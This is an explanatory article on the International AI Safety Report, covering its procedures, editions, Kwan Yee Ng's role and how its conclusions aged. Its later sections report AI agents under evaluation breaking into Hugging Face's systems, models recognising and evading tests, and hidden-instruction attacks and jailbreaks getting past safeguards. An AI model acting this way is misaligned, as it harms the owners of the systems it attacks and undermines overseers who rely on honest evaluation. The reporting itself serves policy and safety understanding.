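# Kwan Yee Ng and the International AI Safety Report

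## What is the International AI Safety Report, and who decides what it says?

Kwan Yee Ng works on international AI governance at Concordia AI, a social enterprise based in Beijing, and has been in the writing group for every edition of the International AI Safety Report. The report is meant to give about thirty governments, including China's, a shared account of what scientists know about the risks of advanced AI.

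The project began at the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On the second day, the countries present agreed to support an international review of research on "frontier AI", meaning the most capable models of the time. The text of the agreement, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), lists 29 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union. As host, Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair the work. His team was to summarise existing research and identify where more was needed, make no policy or regulatory recommendations, and publish before the next summit.

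Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, took the idea from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, as he explained in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In February 2024 a UK government press release, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, also cited IPCC practice as a source for the working rules. In both cases, experts review the literature for governments and leave the policy choices to them. But nearly every state belongs to the IPCC, and governments approve its summaries for policymakers line by line, whereas nobody outside Bengio's team approves any line of the AI report. This makes the text quicker to produce (the first edition took about six months) and harder for a government to weaken. Being listed as a participant therefore doesn't mean that a country has agreed to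 any sentence in the report.

### What falls within the report

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) sorts the evidence under three questions: what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses, and what techniques can reduce those risks.

The definition of "general-purpose AI" separates models from systems. A model is the trained mathematical core, such as GPT-4. A system is the product that developers build around one or more models, such as the ChatGPT app. A model is general-purpose if it can perform a wide variety of tasks, or if developers can adapt it to do so, and it remains so if someone later tunes it for a narrower job. A system is general-purpose if it contains a general-purpose model. A model doesn't need to handle a mix of text, images and sound to qualify. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, counts because it handles enough different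 tasks within one field.

"General-purpose AI" is easy to confuse with "artificial general intelligence", which usually refers to a possible future AI that equals or surpasses people at all or almost all cognitive tasks. General-purpose AI is a much less demanding category, and many such systems are already on the market. The report concentrates on the most capable of these at the time of writing and on what may follow them. It leaves out the risks of "narrow" AI, which does one specific task or a few similar ones, and leaves autonomous weapons to other forums. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) attributes the restriction partly to a lack of time, but both later editions keep it.

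### How an edition comes together

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) contains the working rules, which date from February 2024. Officials wrote them for the first two publications and planned a review before any more, so Bengio, Clare and colleagues' (2026) description of their own process is a better guide to the latest edition. The two accounts fit together well enough to follow a draft from start to finish.

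The Chair first sets the report's scope, with advice from the Expert Advisory Panel. Governments and international bodies nominate the panel's members. The Chair also appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers. The writing team for the 2026 edition had more than 30 members: two lead writers (Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl), three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24 that included Ng. Outside specialists read the early drafts.

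A consolidated draft then goes to three groups of readers: the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and a set of companies and civil society organisations. Under the 2024 rules, the panel should meet at least twice for each report. The senior advisers in 2026 included the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. The company reviewers that year included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses. The 2025 list did not include OpenAI, but it did include Zhipu, a Chinese developer that is missing from the 2026 list.

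A secretariat collects the panel's comments and coordinates the edits. It is based at Britain's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025), with more staff at Mila, the Quebec research institute where Bengio works. The writers, the leads and the Chair consider the reviewers' comments and incorporate those they think appropriate, and no reviewer has a veto.

If panel members disagree, the Chair and the secretariat first look for consensus. If that fails, the Chair decides. Panel members then see a near-final version, and any who still object may have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The Interim Report has a section called "Differing views". The two later editions list no such section in their tables of contents, though objections could have been recorded in footnotes instead.

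The number of experts given in a press release can include advisers as well as writers. Of the 96 experts behind the 2025 Report, about two-thirds were advisers (32 senior advisers and 33 panel members). The Chair, a scientific lead, a lead writer and 28 members of the writing group wrote the text.

### Who has the last word

The 2024 rules give Bengio, as Chair, the final decision on the report's scope, the membership of the writing group and the content, down to the wording. According to each published edition, the independent experts who wrote the text had full discretion over it, jointly and under the Chair's leadership. Both descriptions can be true, since a Chair with final authority may seldom need to use it. There is no public record of how often Bengio has overruled the writers.

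The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) goes further, claiming that neither industry nor government had any influence over the content. That is too strong if taken literally, because government nominees and company staff commented on the drafts and the writers adopted some of their suggestions. Bengio thanks the industry and civil society reviewers for making the 2025 Report more comprehensive. The procedures do support the weaker claim that no government or company could insist on a change. Britain's position is somewhat delicate because it commissioned the report, supplies most of the secretariat and holds the copyright. It has also promised to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a permanent home. Bengio has written that the British government agreed to give the scientists complete independence, and nothing in the published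 procedures contradicts this.

The International AI Safety Report is barred from making policy recommendations, a rule that has held through all three editions. It can still discuss techniques that regulators could require, and the 2026 edition has chapters on risk management practices and on building society's resilience, from which an official can work out fairly easily which measures have good evidence behind them. The Report also offers governments help with what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm.

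The other rule is a disclaimer. The first two editions state that the report does not represent the views of the Chair, any individual in the writing or advisory groups, or any government that supported the work. The 2026 edition softens this to "does not necessarily represent". The disclaimer covers even Bengio, who has ultimate responsibility for every sentence. The rules give all contributors, including writers such as Ng, shared credit for the whole report, and a finding in it is no evidence of what any one of them thinks.

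### Three editions and a change of scope

The report has had three names. It was the "State of the Science" report in the Bletchley agreement, then became the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, and has been the International AI Safety Report since January 2025.

| Edition | Published | Summit | Experts | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Report (*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*) | May 2024 | Seoul, May 2024 | 75 | Broad: misuse, malfunctions and effects on society, including bias, environment, privacy and copyright |
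| 2025 Report (*International AI Safety Report*) | 29 January 2025 | Paris, February 2025 | 96 | As broad as before, plus open-weight models |
| 2026 Report (*International AI Safety Report 2026*) | 3 February 2026 | India, February 2026 | Over 100 | "Emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities |

Two short Key Updates came out between the second and third of these, in October and November 2025.

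The largest addition in the 2025 Report was a chapter on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The Interim Report had mentioned the dispute over the advantages and dangers of releasing models this way, but stated that it would not go into it. The 2025 Report also reorganised the text for policymakers, marked gaps in the evidence, and gave more space to AI agents, which plan and act towards a goal with little human oversight. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) gained a seat on the panel. The 2025 Report considered evidence published before 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced strong early test results for its o3 model, so Bengio discussed them in a separate Chair's note at the front, written partly in the first person.

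The 2026 Report is narrower. Bengio and colleagues confine it to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and they acknowledge in a footnote that it no longer covers bias, environmental impacts, privacy or copyright. Its contents page also shows no direct successors to the 2025 chapters on the global divide in AI research and on market concentration. The 2026 Report adds a chapter on human autonomy and more specific scenarios of where AI may be by 2030, which draw on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

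Bengio gives two reasons for narrowing the report. Uncertainty is greatest at the frontier, so careful analysis is most useful there, and a narrower report would complement the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, on the Secretary-General's recommendation and after an open call that drew more than 2,600 applications, according to the United Nations. The panel's preliminary report, released on 1 July 2026, covers human rights, culture, child safety and the economy as well as security, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, so he now has a leading role in both efforts.

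The division of work is sensible and brings the report closer to the narrow scope of the 2023 commission, but it makes editions harder to compare. The 2026 edition has no chapter on bias because of a decision about what to cover, not because of a finding that the problem has shrunk.

### Which countries take part

Thirty countries, the EU and the UN nominated panel members for the Interim Report. The countries were those on the Bletchley list plus New Zealand. The same 30 countries nominated members for the 2025 Report, as did the EU, the UN and the OECD. The number of countries fell to 29 for 2026, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) confirms. Much of the publicity refers to "over 30 countries and international organisations", which is accurate only because it counts the three organisations as well as the countries.

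China is on all three lists. Its nominee for the first two editions was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences; the 2026 Report lists countries without naming their representatives. The United States is the only country from the earlier lists that is missing from the 2026 one. Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce sat on the panel for both earlier editions. As late as 4 July 2025, seven months before the 2026 list was published, the membership page of the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* still listed an American, Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel in the same department.

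When the 2026 Report came out, Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to sign the final version. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment, and it is unclear whether the United States objected to something in the text or was pulling back from international agreements in general. The 2024 rules have no signing step for countries, so the visible effect is a missing name on the contributors' page. The 2026 writing group still includes American researchers, from Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Carnegie Mellon and Princeton.

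## What did Kwan Yee Ng contribute, and what can be attributed to her?

Ng came to AI from international relations. She has a bachelor's degree in the subject from the London School of Economics and a master's from Peking University, where she was a Yenching Scholar. She was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a now-closed centre that studied very large risks to humanity. She then worked with Wang Jisi, a scholar of Chinese foreign policy, at Peking University's Institute for International and Strategic Studies. These details come from *Kwan Yee Ng*, an undated profile on the website of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), where she is a research affiliate.

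Ng works at Concordia AI, which has offices in Beijing and Singapore. Her work there has included its dealings with the UN and the AI summits, research on AI safety in China, and "Track II" dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts. She was still a senior program manager in April 2025, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Kwan Yee NG* (2025). Her most recent known title, Head of International AI Governance, appears in Concordia AI's *AI Governance in Singapore*, the page for an event some time after July 2025.

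Ng has also kept working with people from the International AI Safety Report. *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a document linked to a May 2026 scientific exchange on AI safety, lists her on its contributors' page as one of the writing coordinators. Two of its lead writers, Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, also worked on the International AI Safety Report.

### What she told Western audiences in 2024

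In May 2024, the month of the Interim Report, Ng and Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, were guests on the Carnegie Council podcast episode *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). The host asked what would most surprise Western listeners. Ng began by describing an argument that had become influential after the launch of ChatGPT, that AI is a zero-sum contest between China and the West and that China does not care about the risks or is unlikely to act on them. She said this raised the question of how much China does care and whether it will take meaningful action. The statement on the episode's page that AI safety is much more advanced in China than people generally appreciate is the Carnegie Council's wording, not hers.

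Ng's own views are easier to identify in *AI Policy in China*, a talk that the research organisation FAR.AI put online in October 2024. She based it on a Concordia report and went through Chinese policy from the most binding measures to the least.

The strictest measures are three sets of binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI services. So far, they had focused mainly on social stability and data security. But they require developers to register their models with the government and assess the models' safety themselves, and Ng argued that regulators could use these requirements for other purposes. If regulators began to worry that AI might help someone build a biological weapon, they could plausibly ask developers to include that risk in the self-assessment.

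Some of the softer measures already addressed such dangers. In February 2024, TC260, one of China's official standards committees, published the technical document that most self-assessments follow. It advised developers to watch for long-term risks, including deception, self-replication and misuse for biological or chemical weapons. It set no concrete tests for these, and the first draft of the national standard based on it, in May, did not specify them. TC260 then discussed frontier risks at length in a separate governance framework.

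Ng gave most weight to the Communist Party's third plenum in July 2024, whose resolution proposed oversight systems for AI safety. The official study materials, which Xi Jinping co-edited, classed AI safety as a matter of public safety and national security, alongside biological security and natural disasters. She called this one of the strongest public signals of concern at the top of the Chinese system, but said nobody yet knew how officials would carry out the resolution. She doubted that a national AI law would come quickly. A senior official of the legislature had recently suggested a preference for existing rules and local trials.

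The talk is good evidence that by 2024 Chinese officials were discussing many of the same dangers as Western officials, but weaker evidence that they were doing much about them. Ng acknowledged that the binding rules in her examples addressed other problems, and that the measures on frontier risk were voluntary, in draft or statements of intent. A few months later, in February 2025, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which it describes as its counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers the launch an important sign of where the Chinese debate is going, but notes that Beijing's push for AI-led growth has also become stronger.

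Ng is speaking for herself or for Concordia in all of this, so it can be quoted as her view, unlike the International AI Safety Report.

### Her place in the writing group

Ng is one of only four people in the writing groups for the Interim Report, the 2025 Report and the 2026 Report. The others are Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, Casper (then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology) and Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute. The Interim Report lists a writing group of 16, including the lead writer, Daniel Privitera. The 2025 Report lists 28 writers besides Privitera, and the 2026 Report lists 24, not counting the nine lead writers, chapter leads and core writers above them.

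All 15 of the interim writers who worked under Privitera stayed for the 2025 Report, but 11 of them left before the 2026 edition, which also had new lead writers. The Chair appoints the writers, so Bengio presumably thought Ng worth keeping. This is modest praise, and about the only judgement of her work that the lists support.

She did not write for either Key Update. Bengio names 14 writers besides the leads for the October 2025 update and nine for the November update. Mavroudis worked on the first and Casper on the second, while Bommasani, like Ng, worked on neither. The updates were short texts written by small teams between two full editions, so her absence from them probably means very little.

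Nobody outside the project can tell how much of the report Ng wrote. The sections are unsigned, and the writers are listed alphabetically after the lead writer, so Ng's position doesn't show how much she contributed. In the 2025 list, only Elizabeth Seger is listed with a role ("generalist writer"), while the others have only their affiliations. A member of the writing group could have written a whole section or a few paragraphs.

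Employers sometimes say which section a writer worked on. The University of Cambridge named the section that its researcher Tiancheng Hu worked on in 2026. Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* credits Sayash Kapoor with leading a section on open foundation models, which matches the 2025 chapter on open-weight models. There seems to be no such statement about Ng. In its account of the May 2024 Seoul summit, Concordia AI mentions only that she was a member of the writing group, and AIGI calls her a writer for the report.

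Ng's background is weak evidence of which section she wrote. Her training in international relations would suit the 2025 Report's chapter on the global divide in AI research and development, but that chapter could account only for her 2025 work, since the 2026 edition has no direct successor to it and she was still in the group. Even knowing her section wouldn't show who wrote a particular sentence, because the lead writers, the reviewers and the Chair all contributed to the text after the first draft.

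### Participation from China

Ng is the only writer in any of the three editions who is listed under an organisation based in mainland China. Leila Khalatbari, who wrote for the first two, is listed under the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. In the 2026 edition, Ng is the only writer from an organisation in mainland China or Hong Kong.

The Chinese government took part through its nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel, who was Yi Zeng for the first two editions. As a writer, Ng worked more closely on the text than the nominee did, but she did not represent the Chinese government.

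The other mainland participants also commented rather than drafted. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University, have been senior advisers to all three editions. The developer Zhipu reviewed the 2025 Report. In that edition, the secretariat also thanked Concordia AI, Ng's employer, for support, comments and feedback, which were separate from her own work on the project. Concordia is not among the reviewers for 2026, and Ng, Yao and Zhang are the only writers or advisers in that edition with a mainland affiliation.

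The Chinese contribution to the drafting has been small, at one writer out of 16, 28 or 24, even though China builds some of the most capable models in the world. The number of writers is, however, a poor measure of influence.

### Who got chemistry into the report?

One change between the first two editions appears to have come from Concordia. At the Seoul summit, Tse took part in a ministers' session on the Interim Report. According to the transcript Concordia AI published, he said the section on "dual-use science", meaning research that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends, covered only the misuse of biology. He wanted it to include chemistry and other safety-critical scientific fields. The 2025 Report, published eight months later, has a section called "Biological and chemical attacks".

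The timing is consistent with Chinese influence on the text, and Concordia had at least three ways to make its point: Tse's speech, the organisation's comments on the report, and Ng's seat in the writing group. But these facts alone don't establish that influence.

But many other people could have asked for the same thing. Chemical weapons are an obvious topic to cover alongside biological ones, and Tse pointed to academic labs in China that were already testing AI for dangerous uses in both fields. The 2025 Report had almost twice as many writers as the interim edition, more reviewers, and a general brief to add missing topics. It also didn't do everything Tse had asked, judging by the heading, which adds chemistry but no other sciences.

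The correspondence on the drafts would settle whether Tse's request led to the change. The IPCC publishes the comments on its drafts along with the authors' replies, so a historian can trace a changed sentence back to whoever objected to the old one. Bengio's team has released no such record. Without it, Tse may have caused the change, he may have been one of several people who asked for it, or the writers may have planned it before he spoke. If his request did succeed, the credit would belong to him. There is no evidence that Ng proposed the change, supported it or worked on the section.

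Tse's speech also shows why Concordia's positions shouldn't be attributed to the report. He quoted the Interim Report on the uncertainty of AI's future, and concluded that governments should apply the precautionary principle and agree on "red lines", risks that the world would refuse to tolerate. He also wanted continuous testing for early warnings and agreed responses for when a system approached a line. These are policy recommendations, which Bengio's writers, including Ng, may not make in the report.

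### The case for two reports

Ng has co-authored one assessment of the report itself, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues' *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* (August 2024), which has 24 authors. The paper came out of a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative held that July.

It calls the Interim Report the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks of advanced AI. (A reader may want to discount the praise slightly, since one of the authors had helped to write the thing.) It then sets out four limits of the process:

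- The scope was narrow. By covering only general-purpose AI, the report left out recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which already affect whole societies.
- It dealt with risks and not benefits, though many governments care at least as much about the benefits. Ireland's panel member had objected to the tone.
- Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich. Britain alone set the procedures, and it gave the Chair full editorial control.
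- The writers used only published sources. They had no means of taking in classified or company data, or views from the public.

Pouget and colleagues thought such compromises were inevitable in a new and urgent project. They also claimed that no single body could fix all four, because the remedies conflict. Bringing in more countries means covering more topics, which slows the work and gives governments more to disagree about. Insisting on peer-reviewed research keeps standards high but misses much of the newest evidence, which companies hold or publish informally. Governments that help draft the findings are more likely to act on them, but also more likely to weaken them.

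So they proposed two reports. The UN would run one, modelled on the IPCC, covering both benefits and risks, with governments closely involved and a cycle of several years. Independent scientists would write the other every year, covering only the risks of advanced AI. This would continue what Bengio's team was already doing, but with a permanent host and wider participation. The two reports would share some experts or staff, but neither would have to wait for the other.

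The authors admitted that finding a host was the weak point. They compared three candidates. The network of national AI safety institutes had technical knowledge, but its members were few and friendly with one another. It was unclear whether China would set up its own institute, or whether the network would welcome it if it did. (China launched a counterpart in 2025, which settled only the first question.) The OECD had long experience of producing annual expert reports but a reputation as a rich countries' club. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, was the most inclusive but had the least certain funding. If none of these worked out, Britain might have to continue as host for a while.

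It seems fair to attribute to Ng the general case for two reports and a willingness to criticise publicly a process she was part of, but not any one of the four criticisms. The authors warn that, with so many names on the paper, authorship does not imply agreement with every point. They credit Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis as equal first authors and Jon Bateman and Robert Trager as core contributors. Ng is among the other 20, who are listed in roughly alphabetical order. The workshop ran under the Chatham House rule, so nobody may reveal who said what.

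### What became of the proposal

There are now two reports, though not quite the two in the paper.

| | Proposal of August 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the UN text | Scientists and governments together | 40 independent experts |
| Pace of the UN work | A cycle of several years | Annual reports, with short briefs in between |
| Subject of the UN work | A broad range of risks and benefits | Opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military |
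| Subject of the independent report | Risks of advanced AI | "Emerging risks" at the frontier |
| Host of the independent report | A permanent international body | Britain's AI Security Institute, with staff at Mila |

The independent report has followed the plan fairly closely, except that it still has no permanent home. The UN departed from the plan in August 2025, when the General Assembly created a scientific panel whose findings don't require approval from governments or the UN. Pouget and colleagues had advised against this because they feared that a purely scientific process inside the UN would give less attention to the gravest risks and lose the political backing that comes from involving governments.

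The choice was contentious. Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), he recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have some say over the panel's administration and a larger part in nominating its experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies, but Oweke doubts that this will work either, since four of the 40 members have their main jobs at American ones.

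Independence has at least made the panel fast. It first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report within four months, in time for a UN conference on AI governance in Geneva. An IPCC assessment takes six or seven years. Xinhua reported that the preliminary report includes health, education and agriculture, so it has the breadth that Bengio's report lacks. The panel's first thematic brief, announced on 21 September 2026, was about loss of control, so the fear that the UN would neglect the gravest risks has not come true so far.

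The brief responded to an incident that summer in which AI agents being evaluated at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that stopping the agents this time did not guarantee that people could reliably control more capable ones.

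The International AI Safety Report covers this subject directly, with a section on loss of control in every edition. Some overlap was unsurprising, since Bengio leads both efforts. Amandeep Gill, the UN's member of the advisory panel for the report's first two editions, also coordinates the UN panel's secretariat. The paper had recommended sharing people in this way to keep the two reports coordinated.

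The International AI Safety Report and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI do not yet define loss of control the same way. The report uses the term when AI systems are operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The panel uses it when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, which is a easier condition to meet. An agent that ignored its operators for a day before they shut it down could meet the panel's definition and fall well short of the report's.

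## How strong was the evidence, and have the conclusions held up?

The first two editions are only as reliable as the published research behind them. Because AI advances faster than academic journals publish, the writers accepted work that had not been peer reviewed. Bengio instead lists six signs of a good source: it makes an original contribution, engages with earlier research, deals fairly with objections, explains its methods, admits their limits, and has influenced other scientists. These criteria are reasonable but leave a lot to the writers' judgement. The last also counts against the newest research, which has had little time to influence other scientists.

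Company research is a particular problem because developers know their own models best but have a commercial interest in how those models look. To avoid conflicts of interest, Bengio took no input from company representatives for the Interim Report, though the writers still cited company papers. In the first Key Update, Bengio uses an asterisk to mark any work published by an AI company and any preprint with at least half of its authors at an AI company. This shows readers which evidence came from companies, but they still have to judge how reliable it is.

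It is harder to allow for what companies don't publish. They often share little about a model before its release, for commercial and safety reasons, and much of the research on biological and chemical weapons is classified. Most published tests are what Bengio calls "spot checks" of a model in a limited set of situations, and they can overestimate or underestimate what it would do in others.

Summaries can also lose details. In the October 2025 update, Bengio reports that an AI system in an American government competition found 77% of a set of "synthetic" (artificial) software flaws. In the summary of the 2026 Report by Bengio and colleagues, what appears to be the same result becomes 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". Someone who read only the summary would probably think the system had found flaws that nobody had planted.

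The evidence has improved since 2023, but unevenly. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the 2026 Report, told a Washington seminar that the team now had many more evaluations and concrete cases to draw on, as Xu reported in *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (2026). Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity, but they still rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for risks that depend on future capabilities.

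### The evidence dilemma

The "evidence dilemma" starts from the observation that some risks grow suddenly. Bengio gives the example of students cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. If a risk can grow that quickly, a government that waits for proof will have little time to respond, so preparing early is more valuable. But while the evidence is incomplete, nobody knows whether the risk will materialise. In the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues add that premature measures could fail or even do harm.

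Companies and governments are working on two ways to ease the dilemma. One is to agree on safeguards in advance and apply them only when a test shows a warning sign. The other is to require developers to produce evidence that a model is safe before they release it. Both are sensible, but they depend on tests that detect danger in time.

The dilemma doesn't settle which mistake would be worse for a government to make. The Interim Report came closest to an answer in its conclusion, where Bengio invoked the precautionary principle to argue for an urgent effort to build consensus and understand the risks. That is a mild form of precaution, since it calls for research and agreement but no restrictions.

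### What the experts disagreed about

The contributors disagreed about whether AI progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, and their views ranged as widely in January 2025 as in May 2024.

Much of this was an argument about "scaling", the practice of training models with ever more data and computing power. The computing power used to train leading models had been growing about fourfold a year. If that continued, Bengio reported, some models would use roughly 100 times as much by the end of 2026 as the largest of 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. Optimists thought this growth, plus refinements to existing methods, would fix faults such as unreliability on long tasks. Sceptics thought fixing them would take research breakthroughs, which are hard to predict. It was also unclear whether developers could find enough data, chips, money and electricity.

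Experts broadly agreed that the models of the time were not capable enough to cause loss of control, but they disagreed about how likely it was in the next several years. Some considered it implausible, some likely, and others thought the probability was modest but the possible damage serious enough to deserve attention.

According to Bengio, such differences often came from expectations about how fast capabilities would advance, what society would do to limit the risks, and how well those measures would work. Two experts could therefore agree on everything a current model can do and still disagree about the danger because only one trusted governments and companies to respond in time, and better tests of today's models would not settle that disagreement.

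### Ireland's objection

The Interim Report records dissenting views from only one panel member, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland. He found its general tone excessively negative. Although the report acknowledged that the future of AI was open, he thought its language could suggest that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might therefore take the report less seriously. He also asked for more on education, democracy and the regulation of social harms, and called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

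In the report's defense, its subject is risk. Bengio states that it does not try to assess the benefits of AI, and a survey of what can go wrong will be gloomy, just as a list of a drug's side effects is. This defense answers the charge of imbalance better than the charge of fatalism, which is about the report's wording.

Seoighe seems to have had a point about the wording. The key findings of the 2025 Report include a new paragraph that begins "AI does not happen to us" and acknowledges that uncertainty about the future can make people fatalistic. Bengio also writes near the front that AI helps people and organisations in most of its applications. There is no public record of whether Seoighe's note prompted these changes, but they directly address his complaint.

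### How quickly the text aged

The 2025 Report was out of date before it came out, because OpenAI released its early test results for o3 after the writers' cut-off date. o3 did far better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science, and beat many human experts on some of them. In his Chair's note, Bengio admitted that many experts, including him, had until recently thought one of these results was out of reach.

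He concluded only that the results suggested progress might stay fast or speed up, and that developers could get more out of a model by letting it use more computing power on each problem. Nobody outside OpenAI knew how o3 performed on open-ended work, and there was no information to confirm or rule out major new risks. He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since the risk chapters were written.

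By October 2025, Bengio had concluded that the field was moving too quickly for one publication a year. The first Key Update covered capabilities and risks, and the second, in November, covered safeguards.

| Subject | 2025 Report | Key Updates, late 2025 | 2026 Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Expert-level results on some science and programming tests | Gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems | Agents reliably finish some half-hour coding tasks, against under 10 minutes a year earlier |
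| Biology | One company raises its risk rating from "low" to "medium" | Three developers add safeguards as a precaution | Still hard to tell how far practical obstacles hold back would-be attackers |
| Cyberattacks | AI can do tasks of low and medium complexity | Criminal and state-linked groups use AI, but full attacks still need human guidance | More evidence of use in real attacks |
| Telling tests from real use | Modest progress towards evading oversight | A small number of studies, mostly in laboratories | More common, so tests could miss dangerous capabilities |

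Many of the gains in capability came from "reasoning models", which developers train to work through a problem in steps before answering. Progress was fast but depended less than before on larger models, so the argument about scaling was partly out of date. The best systems solved about 40% of a set of real software problems in late 2024 and over 60% in mid-2025. They did much worse at realistic work. In a customer service simulation, the best agents completed fewer than 40% of the tasks, and in a test of open-ended jobs on the web, such as planning trips, the best model succeeded 12% of the time.

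These figures are also out of date. Bengio put the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields, at about 26% in August 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind introduced the biological safeguards before the evidence was conclusive, which is one way to respond to the evidence dilemma. Anthropic and OpenAI had no proof that their models could help a novice make a weapon, but could not rule it out. Google DeepMind saw an early warning sign in its model's technical knowledge.

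Such safeguards were getting better but still easy to defeat. In the November update, Bengio reported that attackers who hid instructions in a model's input got past its defences about half the time when given ten tries. Developers responded by layering several safeguards, so one might catch what another missed. The number of companies with a published plan for managing severe risks more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12.

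Models' growing ability to recognise tests is the most awkward change for the report, which relies heavily on evaluation results. If a model behaves differently when it detects an evaluation, good results are weaker evidence of safety.

### Cyber offence

In May 2024, Bengio's team found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks. That was a fair reading of the research at the time, but later models have made it out of date.

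Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that the model tries to break into. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended one. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models, all working without human help:

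- GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs.
- GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11. An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).
- GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, failed every time.

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

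The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the attacker a head start. The missing security team may matter most, because in Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, though it did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

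The public versions also have safeguards. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still worked. Safeguards on closed models may also only delay misuse. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that freely downloadable models were about half a year behind the best closed ones.

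Real attacks have changed more slowly than test results. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates in September 2026, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November, the NCSC had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, but faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale.

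The 2025 Report also left open whether AI would help attackers or defenders more, and that caution still looks right. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that attackers have the advantage for now because they can use AI more freely. But defenders are gaining too. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month.

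### Biological weapons

The earlier caution has held up better in biology. The Interim Report found no strong evidence that AI made biological weapons easier to obtain than they already were with the internet. By January 2025 there was more reason for concern, but Bengio still stressed that a real attempt would take substantial resources and expertise.

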